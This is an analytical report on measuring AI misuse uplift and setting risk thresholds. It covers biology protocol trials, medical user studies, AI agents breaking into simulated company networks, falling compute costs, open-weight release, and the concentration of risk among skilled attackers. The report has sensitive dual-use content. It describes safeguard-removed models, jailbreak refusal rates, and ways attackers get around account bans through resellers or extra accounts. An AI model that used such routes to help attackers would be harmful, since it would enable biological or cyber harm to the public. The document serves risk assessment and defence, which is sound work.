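Anthropic has run smaller trials on tasks closer to weapons work. In the early trials, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

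A later series used people with more training. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Each had 16 hours. Graders used a 96-point scale with 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic published these averages in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards:

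| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone with tools | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable, and even the best individual protocol had two. Carrying out a perfect protocol in the laboratory would still be difficult, even for experts.

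The averages for successive models should be compared with caution. Biologists who used Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than those who used the older Opus 4.5. In a group of ten, one person making ten extra failures would raise the average by that much. The Opus 4.5 group could also spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger, but it is also based on only about a dozen people.

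Mythos Preview did about as well alone as the biologists did with it. Its five solo protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those the biologists wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that novices failed to improve on the model's own work, and the same pattern appeared here among people with doctorates. If an attacker can run the model with suitable tools, the average biologist's performance with it understates the quality of the written protocol the attacker would get.

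### Adding an expert in prompting

Anthropic does not list a virology protocol trial among its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5. In one of the exercises it ran instead, it paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using language models. A well-resourced team could hire such a person, so this setup is much closer to adversary-matched elicitation for that kind of team. The pairs had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against an imaginary engineered fungus, a task chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons research because it needs similar skills.

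Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialists on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic interpreted the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, which is the concern of its threshold for novel weapons.

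Six pairs is a very small sample, though. If specialists and generalists had been equally good, generalists would have taken both of the top two places one time in five by chance. No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measurement.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, the specialists did slightly better. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The two exercises suggest that generalists with the model and an expert prompter come close to specialists with the same help, at least in a written plan, but they are too small to show which group is better.

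Two other exercises with Mythos 5 had less striking results. In one, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a heavy user of language models, planned a biological catastrophe, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. In the other, a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for the first group, but the comparison is weak because the second group had only three people.

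Anthropic concluded from experience that getting the most out of a model still takes expertise in both science and language models, and often repeated attempts. When users steered the model poorly, its performance fell quickly. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to run larger human trials.

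### Where does the ability get lost?

The clearest measurement of the gap comes from medicine, where researchers can recruit many more people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify a likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three models or another source of the person's choice.

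| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. A test of the models alone would have suggested that they were nearly perfect diagnostic assistants, but they helped ordinary users no more than a web search or whatever else people normally use.

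Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. A right answer also helps only if the user recognises it and acts on it. As with the stages of an attack, the chances multiply:

chance of success = (user supplies the needed facts) × (model answers correctly) × (user accepts the right answer)

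Suppose, with invented figures, that users supply the needed facts 60% of the time, that the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has those facts, and that users accept a correct answer 60% of the time. The overall success rate is then about 34%. Testing the model on a complete description of the case measures only the 95%.

The same losses appear in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. About 40% of the participants who used models never uploaded an image, so the models could not examine their cells or equipment. For DNA assembly, the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials, and a novice has little chance of noticing such errors. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Laboratory work also adds a fourth term to the product, which is whether the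 user can carry out a correct instruction.

Users who know the field draw out more of a model's ability. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students were randomly assigned to diagnose cases with or without a model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Bean and colleagues, whose study used different cases and models. But medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, which would raise both of the terms that depend on the user.

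For misuse, this suggests that the people who gain most may be those who know enough to ask good questions but not enough to manage without the answers, rather than complete beginners or leading specialists. Several people who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought the model helped most where they knew least, but one expert tester warned that they may have been unable to spot its mistakes there. Testers' reports of how much a model helped are therefore a poor substitute for graded results.

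### What an average hides

An average combines people who used the models very differently. In Hong and colleagues' eight-week study, some participants generated almost no text with the models, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, which the researchers take as evidence against a simple relation between use and success. But the interval for each one-standard-deviation increase in use was wide, from a fall of about 30% in the odds of success to nearly a tripling, so the data cannot show whether heavy use was worthless or quite valuable.

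A trial can't easily reproduce the motivation of someone determined to build a weapon. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and barred them from studying the tasks at home. Most came to almost every session. Someone determined to build a weapon could work evenings and weekends, buy a course or ask an acquaintance, but would have to work in secret and might give up after a month of unpaid work and contaminated cultures. The trial's average could therefore be too high or too low for such a person.

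The length of a trial can also change the size of the effect. Half the model group had succeeded at growing cells after about 31 days, and half the internet group after about 45. If the trial had stopped after five weeks, models would have looked more useful than they did at the end. A longer trial might have further narrowed the gap in growing cells as the internet group caught up. But it might have widened the gap in virus production, because participants could start that harder task only after growing the cells, and those who grew them sooner had more time left for it.

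Four hours of training is also little practice with a tool someone will depend on for months. Hong and colleagues think their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and suggest giving future participants more training. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping them. They may have found real limits of the models or stopped looking for better ways to use them. More training would help to separate these explanations.

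Finally, trial results go out of date quickly. Participants in the laboratory trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues published six months after the final session. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own scored 58% on the virology test where novices with mid-2025 models had scored 28%. Higher test scores had not carried over to the laboratory before, so this doesn't show that novices would now do twice as well there. But a null result with models like o3 is weak evidence about how novices would do with Mythos 5.1.

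### Could the best tenth have gained anyway?

A model could help a few people a great deal without visibly changing the average. Suppose that the best tenth of novices complete the three central tasks 40% of the time with only the internet, and everyone else 3% of the time. The overall rate is 6.7%, close to what Hong and colleagues observed. If models double the best tenth's success rate to 80% and do nothing for the rest, the overall rate rises to 10.7%. That four-point rise is about three extra successes in a group of 77 people, which is well within the trial's interval.

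Looking only at the people who finished does not show whether able people gain more from models. The researchers saw each person under only one condition, so the four who succeeded with models might have succeeded without them. To find out, researchers need to identify able people by something other than whether they finished, such as a test of reasoning or earlier laboratory grades.

Hong and colleagues used a test of non-verbal reasoning to check whether the benefit of models depended on the user's ability. People who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of success at growing cells. The effect of having models looked about the same for high and low scorers, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 2.27, so the benefit (as an odds ratio) could have fallen by more than half or more than doubled with each standard deviation of reasoning ability. The researchers could not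 run this analysis for the harder tasks because too few people completed them.

The best performers may also gain less than average because they need less help. In Anthropic's virology trials, biologists' protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with the newer Mythos Preview, but the best protocol in each group had two. Each "best" result comes from a single person, so this could easily be chance. Even so, an improvement in the average doesn't necessarily mean that the best performers improved, or vice versa.

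A trial of the best tenth of novices would need only about 20 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 80%. To find those 40 people, researchers would first have to screen around 400 novices with a test that predicts laboratory success. Even this trial would probably miss people in the top thousandth. A group of 77 randomly chosen people has about a 7% chance of including one.

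## Does the gap between skilled and ordinary users close over time?

The gap closes quickly for work that a model can do and check on a computer, but much more slowly for work that requires someone to handle materials or get past active defenders. An ability that only a skilled team can draw out this year may become common because newer models need less guidance, computing gets cheaper, skilled people turn their methods into tools, or a developer releases a similar model for anyone to download. A threshold based on typical use therefore has to allow for what typical users will be able to do later, which for an open-weight model means looking at least two years ahead.

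### Models need less guidance

People in the medical study described earlier lost much of the benefit of the model's ability because they left out facts or rejected right answers. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, can avoid some of that loss when the work is done on a computer. For example, an agent attacking a network can scan it for the facts it needs and test whether a password works, so the user may only have to supply a goal.

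AISI measures how independently models work by the time a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models complete alone with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, task length would grow from one hour to nearly six in a year, compared with less than three at the slower rate.

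Ability can also jump without a new product. In AISI's tests, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

### A hardened network for $168

The strongest evidence that models can attack without expert guidance comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but deliberately left none in this one.

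The models started on a computer with attack tools and a network connection but no passwords. They had to gain control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave them only this objective. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

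| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that rate would be high for an attacker who can try again. At the median price, the lone professional in RAND's second tier, who has $10,000, could pay for about 60 runs.

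Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run company network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated software protected the machines, but no security team or AI defender responded to intrusions. A real team would have time to notice an attack that lasts 15 hours. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches issued since September. A router setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended, letting them fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

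A real company might be easier to attack in other respects, because the simulation had no staff to deceive and none of the old systems that companies accumulate. AISI also thinks better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human directing the model could improve the results.

Irregular's independent evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hard challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it did no better against fully hardened targets. Success on one simulated network, helped by a router error, does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any well-defended company.

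An expert in prompting with the same access could hardly have improved on a model that succeeded every time, so prompting skill contributed little to the gap between skilled and ordinary users on this task. But AISI's staff had prepared the attacking machine and chosen a precise technical goal, which a novice might not know how to do. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

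### How quickly does the same result get cheaper?

A user who can't write a better scaffold can partly make up for it by paying to run the model for longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released over 18 months, found the same steady gains from larger computing budgets as the cyber tests described earlier, with no levelling off.

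That money also buys more each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks. They estimate that it falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

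If a result costs C today and its price falls r-fold a year, its cost after t years is

cost = C ÷ r^t

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the trend, 5- to 10-fold a year. The table applies these rates to an effort that costs $10,000 today.

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $770 | $59 |
| 10-fold | $1,000 | $100 |
| 5-fold | $2,000 | $400 |

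Prices also fall faster when a result is new. Roodman and Bye find that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability no competitor offers. An ability that is rare because it is new could therefore become affordable faster than it would at the average rate.

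### Why might attacks not follow benchmark prices?

Roodman and Bye use five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and describe benchmarks as an imperfect proxy for real costs. A benchmark question includes all the information needed to answer it, whereas an attacker has to find the information they need, and a failed attempt may alert the target. A small, cheap model could match a large one on short science questions and still lose track of what it is doing in an attack that takes 15 hours.

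The target also changes, because a company may repair the flaws that an attack relied on, whereas a benchmark score means the same thing two years later. After such a repair, the attacker needs a better result than before, so the falling price of the old one helps little.

Model use is also only part of the cost of an attack. Suppose a criminal group spends $10,000 on an operation, with $4,000 going to the model and $6,000 to servers, stolen accounts and people's time. If the model's price fell 13-fold each year for two years, the model would cost $24 and the whole operation about $6,020. The total would have fallen by 40%, while the price of the model fell by more than 99%.

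In the one direct comparison on an attack task, the cost fell faster than benchmark costs have. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy at about two-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's cost, and OpenAI announced the two models roughly two and a half months apart. A 13-fold yearly fall would have reduced the cost to only about three-fifths over that period. Two models on one network are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that attack costs fall more slowly than benchmark costs.

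### Tools that carry the skill with them

A skilled person can also put what they know into software. If the programmer in the timetable example gave the secretary the improved prompt and the script that counts clashes, the secretary's chance of solving the timetable in two attempts would rise from 10% to 36%, without the secretary learning anything about prompting. Once the programmer has done this, another thousand people can use the same prompt and script with almost no extra work.

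Attackers already have tools of this kind. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct a model through the stages of a break-in. Security professionals first developed them for red teaming, where an organisation hires people to attack its own systems. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention.

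An expert's tool can spread in days if its author publishes it, though a company may keep a scaffold private for years. A test that gives a novice only a chat window would miss the effect of tools that have spread. Testers who want to know what novices can do should give them the best tools already in circulation, and should expect the scaffold that a specialist team builds today to become available later.

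### Open weights remove the account

A developer can monitor, restrict or close the account that a user needs for a hosted model, but has none of these controls over a downloaded model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Larger open models, which need more expensive hardware, may be even closer.

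If the same lag applied to network attacks, a model with roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's ability could run on a home computer by about the end of 2027. That date is uncertain because Epoch AI measured the lag with general tests of knowledge and reasoning and with users' preferences. Open models could take longer to catch up on long attacks. Even so, safeguards on a hosted model probably delay wide access to an ability by months or a few years, unless other developers also hold back.

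### What slows the spread?

Laboratory skill spreads slowly because cheaper computing doesn't make cells grow faster, teach someone to keep a culture free of contamination, or give a novice with one bench the time to test more protocols.

Scarce materials cap the overall chance of success. In the earlier four-stage example, the attacker could succeed at most 2% of the time, however much models helped with the other stages. Controls on materials therefore keep their value as models improve, as long as models don't also make the controls easier to evade.

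Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Emberson (2026, *Disclosed CVEs*) counted about 1,300 serious software flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos Preview. But disclosure helps only where people install the fixes, and it also shows attackers where to look. OpenAI is spending $1 billion over six months on subsidised cyber tools and support for water utilities, community banks and others with little money for security (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*).

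Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more. Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. A hospital that lets an agent change its live network risks cutting off its own staff, while an attacker usually loses little if an agent breaks something.

Safeguards are a further obstacle on hosted models. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A refusal alone would not stop a patient attacker, who could expect one request in twelve to get through if the outcomes were independent. Refusals work better when the developer also closes accounts. If p is the chance that a request succeeds and b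 the chance that a refused request leads to a ban, then an attacker who keeps trying succeeds before being banned with probability

p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × b]

If we assume b is 20%, the better refusals reduce this chance from 78% to 32%. An attacker who can open three accounts still has about a 68% chance, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

### What attackers were doing in autumn 2026

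The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to the offensive frameworks, combined with either cheap, capable open models or resellers who illegally sell access to hosted ones. Attackers who buy from resellers can get around a hosted model's account rules, because the developer may never deal with them directly.

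However, according to Martin, the attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave typical attackers nothing they could not already get. AI added speed, scale and persistence. In the earlier formula for expected harm, these attacks mainly raise N, the number of attempts. Someone who can search a thousand poorly maintained systems in a day will find more ways in, even if the chance of breaking into each one stays the same. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for further activity.

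The number of published cases has also grown. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected.

| Year | Published attacks | Attacks in which AI did part or all of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The database's total slightly more than doubled between 2025 and the first ten and a half months of 2026, while the share of cases in which AI did attack work nearly tripled. Growing interest in the subject could explain part of the increase, because the database counts only what people noticed and wrote up. Still, if the price of models were the main thing holding attackers back, a 13-fold fall in cost would suggest much faster growth in published misuse.

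Other evidence suggests that the rise has been limited so far. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials launching the NCSC's annual report on 3 November said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable increase in incidents between polls of American adults in June and September 2026. However, the second poll came too early to capture most of the rise the NCSC described, and a survey of individuals may not pick up attacks on companies.

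Real attacks rose in September, only five months after the first completed attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network in April. This interval can't be treated as a measured delay, because attackers who exploit old flaws may not need the abilities that AISI tested. In late 2026 the gap between the original security research in the Zero Energy runs and the attacks that the NCSC saw was still wide, and nobody yet knows how long it will last.

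### How far ahead should a threshold look?

The developer of a hosted model needs to look far enough ahead to cover the time until its next assessment plus the time needed to strengthen safeguards. If it reassesses the model every six months and needs three more to build and test new safeguards, it should consider what typical users could do nine months from now. Looking a year ahead would leave some room for delay.

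Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of attack tasks with $100 of computing, each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points, and the threshold is 45%. As computing prices fall, a user with only $100 will be able to buy computing that costs much more today.

| When the user spends $100 | Score if prices fall 5-fold a year | Score if prices fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 30% |
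| In nine months | 35% | 38% |
| In two years | 44% | 52% |

A developer that hosts the model could reasonably treat it as below the threshold for the next nine months and then test again. If the developer published the parameters, typical users might cross the threshold after about 16 months at the faster rate, or 26 at the slower one. By then it could not recall the copies or add safeguards to them.

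The faster rate probably overstates how quickly a particular open-weight model becomes cheaper to use, because the cheapest way to reach an old score is often a newer model. People would still run the old model on better hardware, improve its scaffolds and train it further. Those changes could raise its score for reasons unrelated to price.

A model's release adds less to the danger once similar models are available elsewhere. For a very advanced open-weight model, two years is a safer minimum horizon than the one year that the lag of about a year on general benchmarks might suggest, because open models may take longer to match an ability to attack than a test score, and defenders need time to repair their systems. The horizon should be longer for biological weapons, since vaccines and controls on materials take years to put in place. Testing with a large budget is one way to look that far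 ahead. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. If costs fell 13-fold each year, $1 million of computing would cost about $5,900 after two years.

A developer that is unsure can host a model first and publish its parameters later. Six months of use would reveal some of the tools and jailbreaks that outsiders build, while the developer could still respond to them. If the parameters were stolen, the developer could no longer respond this way, so a developer that can't secure its parameters should test a hosted model with the same two-year horizon.

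## Can a few skilled actors account for most of the risk?

A few skilled actors can account for most of the risk, even when a model barely helps ordinary users, because skilled attackers start much closer to success. Whether they do depends on how much the model helps everyone else. In the most detailed public estimate for biological attacks by lone individuals, people with biology doctorates account for most of the present risk, but people with only an undergraduate degree would account for most of the risk added by a much better model. Estimates for cyberattacks show no consistent pattern.

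### Adding up the risk by group

The formula for expected harm given earlier multiplied the number of attempts, N, by the chance of success, P, and the harm from each success, h. The argument for looking at the tail, meaning the few most skilled attackers, applies that formula to each group separately:

added risk = sum over groups of N × (P with the model − P without it) × h

In this invented example, each attacker tries once a year and every success does the same harm.

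| | Malicious novices | Skilled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 10 |
| Yearly chance of success without the model | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance with the model | 2 in a million | 0.3% |
| Added successes expected per year | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The teams make up 1% of the actors but account for 95% of the added risk. The model doubles a novice's chance of success and triples a team's. These ratios are similar, so the large difference in added risk comes mostly from the teams' much higher chance of success without the model.

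This conclusion depends heavily on the novices' chance of success, however. If the model raised that chance to 50 in a million, novices would add 0.049 expected successes and account for 71% of the added risk. The two groups contribute equally when the novices' chance reaches 21 in a million. At 50 in a million, 19,999 novices in 20,000 still fail, so knowing that novices nearly always fail isn't enough to tell whether they account for much of the added risk. A trial would need tens of thousands of participants to distinguish a chance of 2 in a million from one of 50 in a million.

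The other two terms can also change the answer. If a team's success did ten times as much harm as a novice's, the teams would again account for 80% of the added risk, even with the novices at 50 in a million. A model could also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Another 10,000 novices, each with a chance of 2 in a million, would add as much risk as the ten teams.

### Why the same help can be worth more to a team

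When an attack has several stages, there is reason to expect skilled actors to gain more than novices. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three stages but a 1% chance at the fourth, for which it has no specialist. A novice has a 1% chance at each of the four.

| | Team's chance of success | Novice's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 0.7% | 1 in 100 million |
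| Model raises the fourth stage to 30% | 22% | 30 in 100 million |
| Model raises every stage to at least 30% | 22% | 0.8% |

Help with the fourth stage multiplies both the novice's and the team's chances of success by 30, but only the team's chance rises noticeably. Help with every stage greatly raises the novice's chance, with no further benefit to the team. If a thousand novices and ten teams had that help, the novices would add about eight expected successes a year and the teams about two.

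So the tail argument is strongest for a model that fills one difficult gap, and weaker for a model that can guide someone through a whole project. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, found that many experts think of the barriers to a biological attack as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. In this view, removing one barrier raises the risk somewhat, and the effects of removing several multiply.

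### How concentrated has harm been?

A small share of terrorist attacks causes a large share of the deaths. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes the pattern as a power law, in which the probability of an attack with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). For attacks that killed at least ten people, the estimate of α is 2.4 ± 0.2, and the pattern stayed largely stable over 40 years.

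If deaths followed this law exactly, the attacks that killed at least s people would account for this share of all deaths in attacks that killed ten or more:

share of deaths = (s ÷ 10)^(2 − α)

With α at 2.4, attacks that killed at least 100 people would be about 4% of these attacks but cause 40% of the deaths. That share of deaths would be 63% if α were 2.2 and 25% if it were 2.6, so the estimate varies widely even for a well-studied pattern.

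*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* found that small and large attacks fit a single distribution, though people often regard the worst attacks as a separate kind of event. Forecasts that ignore the distribution's heavy tail would greatly underestimate future casualties. According to *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), the tail is heavier for unconventional weapons than for guns, knives and explosives, but attackers use unconventional weapons much less often.

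These studies measure how concentrated harm is among attacks, but the tail argument needs harm to be concentrated among skilled attackers. One can occur without the other. Righetti cites inflation-adjusted estimates that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Aum killed far fewer people than al-Qaeda, which killed nearly 3,000 with hijacked aircraft.

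In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) also expect rare, catastrophic attacks to cause much of the damage from cybercrime. They had little data on who causes it, because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Criminals also divide the work, so it is unclear whose skill the losses should be attributed to. For example, an initial access broker steals passwords and sells them to a ransomware gang, which does most of the damage.

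*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, notes that the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. It also describes a criminal who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. A demand of that size equals the total losses from nearly 1,400 average complaints, though the victim may not have paid it. The harm in this case seems concentrated in one actor, but that actor had limited technical skills.

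### Have capable groups wanted mass harm?

Very few skilled actors have pursued biological weapons, and fewer still have wanted to start an epidemic. Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of a rich organisation that tried to make biological weapons. Its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, and it then turned to the nerve agent sarin. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. A contagious disease could kill a group's own supporters, while bombs are easier to make and often serve the group's purposes better.

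Righetti estimates that about two science graduates in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic agent if they had been able to. This supports a low N for skilled attackers, but the record has two weaknesses. First, difficulty may have discouraged some people, in which case a model that made the work easier would also increase the number who try. Second, experts Righetti interviewed said Aum and Ted Kaczynski, the American serial bomber, might have chosen viruses if modern biology had been as accessible then as it is now.

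The record is also incomplete. For the poison ricin, public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times as many. An error of that size could reverse the result of the first worked example. If there were 30,000 malicious novices instead of 1,000, and the model raised their chance from 1 to 2 in a million, they would add 0.03 expected successes, more than the ten teams would add.

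### Do skilled actors need a model at all?

The main objection to the tail argument is that skilled actors have the least need for a model and novices can't make use of one. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks, was an anthrax researcher and had no AI model. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with models finished no more often than novices without them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accepts that information alone may not overcome the practical barriers. If both parts of the objection are right, a model adds little risk from either group.

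One reply is that someone who could succeed without a model may still not bother. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a forum post, responds to sceptics who say that a terrorist could eventually find everything through Google Scholar. It treats capability as a matter of how much effort an attack takes, which models can reduce, rather than as something a person either has or lacks.

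Righetti's estimates of how long attackers persist show why the length of a project matters. Of the attackers willing to spend at least one month on a biological weapon, about 16% would continue for six months and 4% for two years. If a model shortened the project from two years to six months for skilled people who already understood the work, about four times as many of them would persist long enough to finish it.

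Another reply is that a team can be skilled on average and still be stuck because it lacks one specialist, like the team in the table of stages. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes this case. Recruiting the specialist can also expose the plot, since anyone the team approaches might report it.

Aum's case supports this reply only in part. The group had money and staff and wanted to kill many people, but its attempt to produce botulinum toxin may have failed because its equipment was not sterile. A model might have identified the contamination, but someone would still have had to keep the equipment clean, and Aum's attempts to spray the toxin also failed.

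### The partly trained majority

The objection also treats attackers as either experts or beginners, when a great many people are in between. Righetti's model counts three groups of potential attackers who would work alone or with up to four others and could afford the equipment. It multiplies six factors:

yearly deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × rate of trying × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

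Operational success means solving problems outside the science, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. In the table's scenario, a future model that helps with both laboratory work and planning would enable an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
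| Could make the virus now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it with the future model | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success, if they can make it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try with the future model | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Share of expected attacks now | 70% | 23% | 8% |
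| Share of the attacks the model adds | 10% | 69% | 21% |

The last two rows come from multiplying Righetti's central estimates, so they ignore the wide ranges around those estimates. On these figures, the biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted but account for 70% of the present risk, which fits the tail argument. Graduates account for most of the attacks the future model would add, because it reaches 20 million of them. Part of their share comes from the assumption that they would attempt attacks twice as often, but without it they would still account for 62% of the added attacks, compared with 19% for the biologists.

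The scenario requires a larger improvement than mid-2025 models could plausibly have given on the main sequence of tasks in the laboratory trial. Among graduates, too, success depends heavily on a persistent few. In a survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters, the median answers imply that only about 5% of would-be attackers would keep going for a year, and that they would account for 63% of the graduates' successes. Righetti concludes that a model would have to speed up novices a great deal within three to six months to make a big difference to the total.

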